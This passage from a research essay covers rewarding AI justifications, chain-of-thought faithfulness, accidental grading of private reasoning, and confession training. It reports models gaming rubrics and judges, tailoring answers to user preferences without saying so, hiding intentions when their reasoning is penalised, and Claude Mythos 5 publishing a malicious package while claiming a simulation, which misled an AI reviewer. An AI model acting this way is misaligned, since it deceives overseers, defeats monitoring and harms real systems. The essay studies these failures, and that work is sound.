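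The exact rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the checking model. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, one checker found successful attacks on 33.3% of the difficult tasks, another on 66.7% and a third on 75.6%. The rates also depend on chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, and for 27 of those tasks, some rubrics were exploitable and others weren't. A developer could use this variation by writing several rubrics and testing each before training.

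An attacker that can read the rubric is also a harsher test than ordinary training, where the policy receives only its rewards. In a small experiment without an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks, and the rubric was used to score them. Whenever at least one of the five answers was honest, the top-scoring answer was honest. Overall, 27.8% of the top-scoring answers broke the evidence rules, compared with 44.4% for answers chosen at random.

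All the remaining failures came from five tasks on which none of the five answers was honest, so a better rubric could not have led to an honest choice. The policy would first have to learn to write answers that explain why the evidence is insufficient, for the reward to reinforce.

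## Whether the rewarded justification is the model's real reason

A model can cite good sources, state accurate confidence and meet every criterion in a rubric, yet give reasons that played no part in producing its answer. In the birthday problem, for example, a model might remember the answer, 23, and add the multiplication afterward. Its response would read the same as one where the multiplication produced the number, so any reward based on the text would give both the same score. Training can therefore improve the argument without changing what causes the answer.

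Rewarding the written justification can indirectly affect how a model reaches its answer when the model needs the written steps to get there. This effect is weak when the model can reach the answer another way, such as by recalling it or guessing what the user wants to hear.

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, though developers often keep the full text private. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful to the model's real reasons, each of which needs a different test.

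| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Add something that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Damage or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning and see whether performance drops |

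Yu and colleagues used the second type of test to measure whether a model relied on its written reasoning. The first type is the most common and the most relevant to rewarding justification.

### Planting a hint

Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the choice. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Because they control the hint, they have evidence about the cause that doesn't depend on the explanation.

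*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the founding demonstration, in 2023, that modern language models can leave out of their reasoning something that influenced their answer. Text suggesting a particular answer significantly changed what the models answered, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length, and they also left out hints they had used. In other tests, reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had influenced their answer.

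Reasoning models seem to explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three early reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the test used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same general improvement, but also unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether river B is longer than river A.

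Leaving out the hint doesn't always show that an explanation is unfaithful. If a model would choose C 10% of the time without the hint and 40% with it, about a quarter of its C answers would have occurred anyway, and an explanation for those could honestly omit the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if "faithful" means that the stated steps contributed to the answer. But the unstated influence may matter most to a reader deciding how far to trust the answer.

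### What 2026 models leave out

In a newer version of the test, the hints reveal what the user would like to hear. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model might learn the user's political leanings from a short profile, or have to infer them from emails or browsing history. This information appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files.

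The researchers counted a case only if the model took no firm position on the same question without the information. They also set a stricter standard than a mention of the hint, since a model can mention a preference without admitting that it shaped the answer. The reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. The rate of undisclosed tailoring was

F × (1 − D)

where F is the share of answers that followed the preference and D is the share of those whose reasoning disclosed the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those disclose it, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

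Across the 15 models, answers followed the preference 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how the model learned of it. Every model disclosed its tailoring less often when the information came from a tool, and the difference in D ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Undisclosed tailoring was also more common with tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 points. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference, and a difference remained when the researchers compared hints that models had rated about equally clear.

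These rates depend on an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. A second judge found more disclosure in every model but reproduced the main patterns. The tool results are especially concerning for research agents trained to cite sources, because these agents get nearly all their information through tools. However, the experiment tested personal preferences, and a model might be more open about the influence of a scientific paper.

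Asking the models to be candid did not reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues instructed them to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed tailoring rose for user messages. A rater who saw longer attributions might wrongly conclude that these models had become more candid.

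The public evidence on the leading closed models is harder to compare. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's scores showed some unfaithful reasoning throughout, but less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. OpenAI has also warned that Astra's reasoning could be less reliable for monitoring, based mostly on tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitors.

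### Should developers grade private reasoning?

A developer who wants faithful reasons might reward a model's private reasoning directly. The main objection is that the model may learn to write whatever pleases the grader. Davies and Bearman summarise earlier research showing that penalising particular content in the reasoning can lead models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

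This objection seems to conflict with process rewards, which grade reasoning on purpose. But grading is safer for steps that the conclusion needs than for statements about motives. A model that removes a false step from a proof leaves a gap that a good verifier can detect, while an argument may read just as well without the sentence "the user seems to want a yes".

An accident at OpenAI provided evidence that some grading of private reasoning does little harm. In 2026, OpenAI found that AI graders had been able to see the private reasoning of some of its models while scoring them during reinforcement learning. It gave an early draft of its account to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for comment. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts.

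OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. Their scores differed no more than those of graders given slightly different instructions.
- It measured monitorability, or how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as reliance on a hint. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
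- It ran experiments that put deliberate pressure on the reasoning. The properties it examined did not change substantially, and all but one experiment had more affected samples than any of the released models.

OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models. Doubt remains about rare content. If the reasoning mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without its average scores visibly changing.

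The review gives the share of all attempts in this example as 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, so the pressure would be ten times weaker than the review calculates. This supports OpenAI's case but doesn't prove it, because the total amount of training is secret and may be enormous. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such content at perhaps 3%.

A larger accident at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for not noticing the error. A developer needs to know what text its graders receive to keep private reasoning free of grading pressure.

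Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough, either. The review of OpenAI's accident notes that rewards for visible answers can also change how a model reasons in private, and that models trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits. It says both effects may matter more than the accident itself. Rewarding a polished explanation could make the private reasoning more polished too, so a developer should run faithfulness tests before and after such training.

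### When an explanation persuades the grader

An unfaithful explanation can also make a grader less accurate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines cases where Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package on a real public site.

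Anthropic later ran an AI reviewer on the record. The reviewer flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results. The claim in the reasoning that everything was simulated had persuaded the reviewer that the actions were permitted.

Anthropic also tested whether the model's behaviour depended on that claim. It replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise hardly changed, at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original method of uploading the package.

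The model may not have been lying when it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and attributes the claim to biased reasoning that favoured continuing the task. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic initially reported that Claude believed it was in a simulation, but now says it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the model wrote.

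Seeing the model's reasoning sometimes helps a reviewer. In another of the incidents, an internal research model noticed that it had caused harm and wrote this down. The same reviewer flagged that incident, but probably would have missed it without the admission. Gema and colleagues also found that an AI monitor detected tailored answers slightly better with the reasoning when the preference was in the user's message, but not detectably better when it came from a tool.

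A developer could have the grader judge the answer and its evidence first, then read the reasoning and judge again. The grader could lower the score for an admission in the reasoning, but raise it for a reassuring statement only after confirming that statement independently. This would have helped in both incidents, but if admissions could only lower the score, the model would also learn to stop making them.

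### Rewarding candid reports separately

OpenAI tried to remove this penalty for honesty by rewarding the answer and the self-report separately. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. DeepSeek's proof generator, by contrast, received one combined reward for its proof and its assessment of the proof.

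Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations. If so, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of its responses, or 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

One experiment used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. One task required sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, much as the models trained on rubrics learned to claim they had met the criteria. The judge became worse at detecting violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its violations.

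OpenAI argues that a truthful report is usually easier to support than a convincing false one. For example, a judge that can't reliably count words can still check a confession that points to a specific sentence and counts its words. Honesty gets more reward when the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial.

That condition can fail for subtle faults. Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of noticing a hidden shortcut but a 10% chance of misunderstanding an honest description of it and marking the description wrong. Denial then succeeds 98% of the time and confession 90%, so training would favour denial. Rewarding confessions should work best for faults that are easy to verify once pointed out.

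Confessions also give more information about what a model did than why it did it. A model can report that it broke a word limit without revealing why it recommended one medicine over another. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as the model not recognising its mistake. A model that doesn't detect a hint's influence on its answer could likewise give an honest report that leaves the hint out.

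Later work has tried to train candour without affecting ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the main model writes its answer. Training the persona therefore can't change the answer, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce it. The paper also describes an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests, which suggests that models trained to admit easily checked errors can become candid about some things that are harder to check.

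### If the reader can check the reasons, does their origin matter?

For a proof, it matters very little whether the justification is the model's real reason. If every step in the birthday calculation is valid, 23 is the right answer whether the model derived it or remembered it. Mathematicians often find a result by intuition and prove it later, and that doesn't make the proof weaker. The developer may still care, because a model that depends on memory is likely to fail on new problems.

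Advice is different when it depends on which facts to include and how much weight to give them. Suppose a user thinks two pension plans are equally likely to be the better one and asks a model to choose. The model recommends plan A 90% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better. If it recommends A, the user's confidence that A is better should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

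Now suppose the model has read emails in which the user already favours A, and it recommends A 90% of the time whichever plan is better. The recommendation should leave the user's confidence at 50%. The facts in the explanation could all be true and well sourced, and the user might learn from them. But the model would have found equally good facts for B if the user had favoured B in the emails, and nothing in the explanation reveals this.

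The model's motives don't matter if the user sees all the relevant considerations, there are few of them, and people agree on how to weigh them. A critic could supply any the model left out. But pension advice involves guesses about inflation, health and future income, and a critic may be able to show only that the other plan has a reasonable case too. The user then has to rely partly on the model's judgement, so it matters what influenced that judgement.

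For advice of this kind, a developer can test the influence directly instead of rewarding the model for describing it. The developer would ask the same question with emails favouring A, emails favouring B and no emails, and would reduce the reward if the model's estimate of which plan pays more changed with the user's preference. The recommendation could still legitimately change, since a user who dislikes risk may be better off with a different plan. In that case, the developer could reward the model only if it names the preference and explains how it affected the recommendation.
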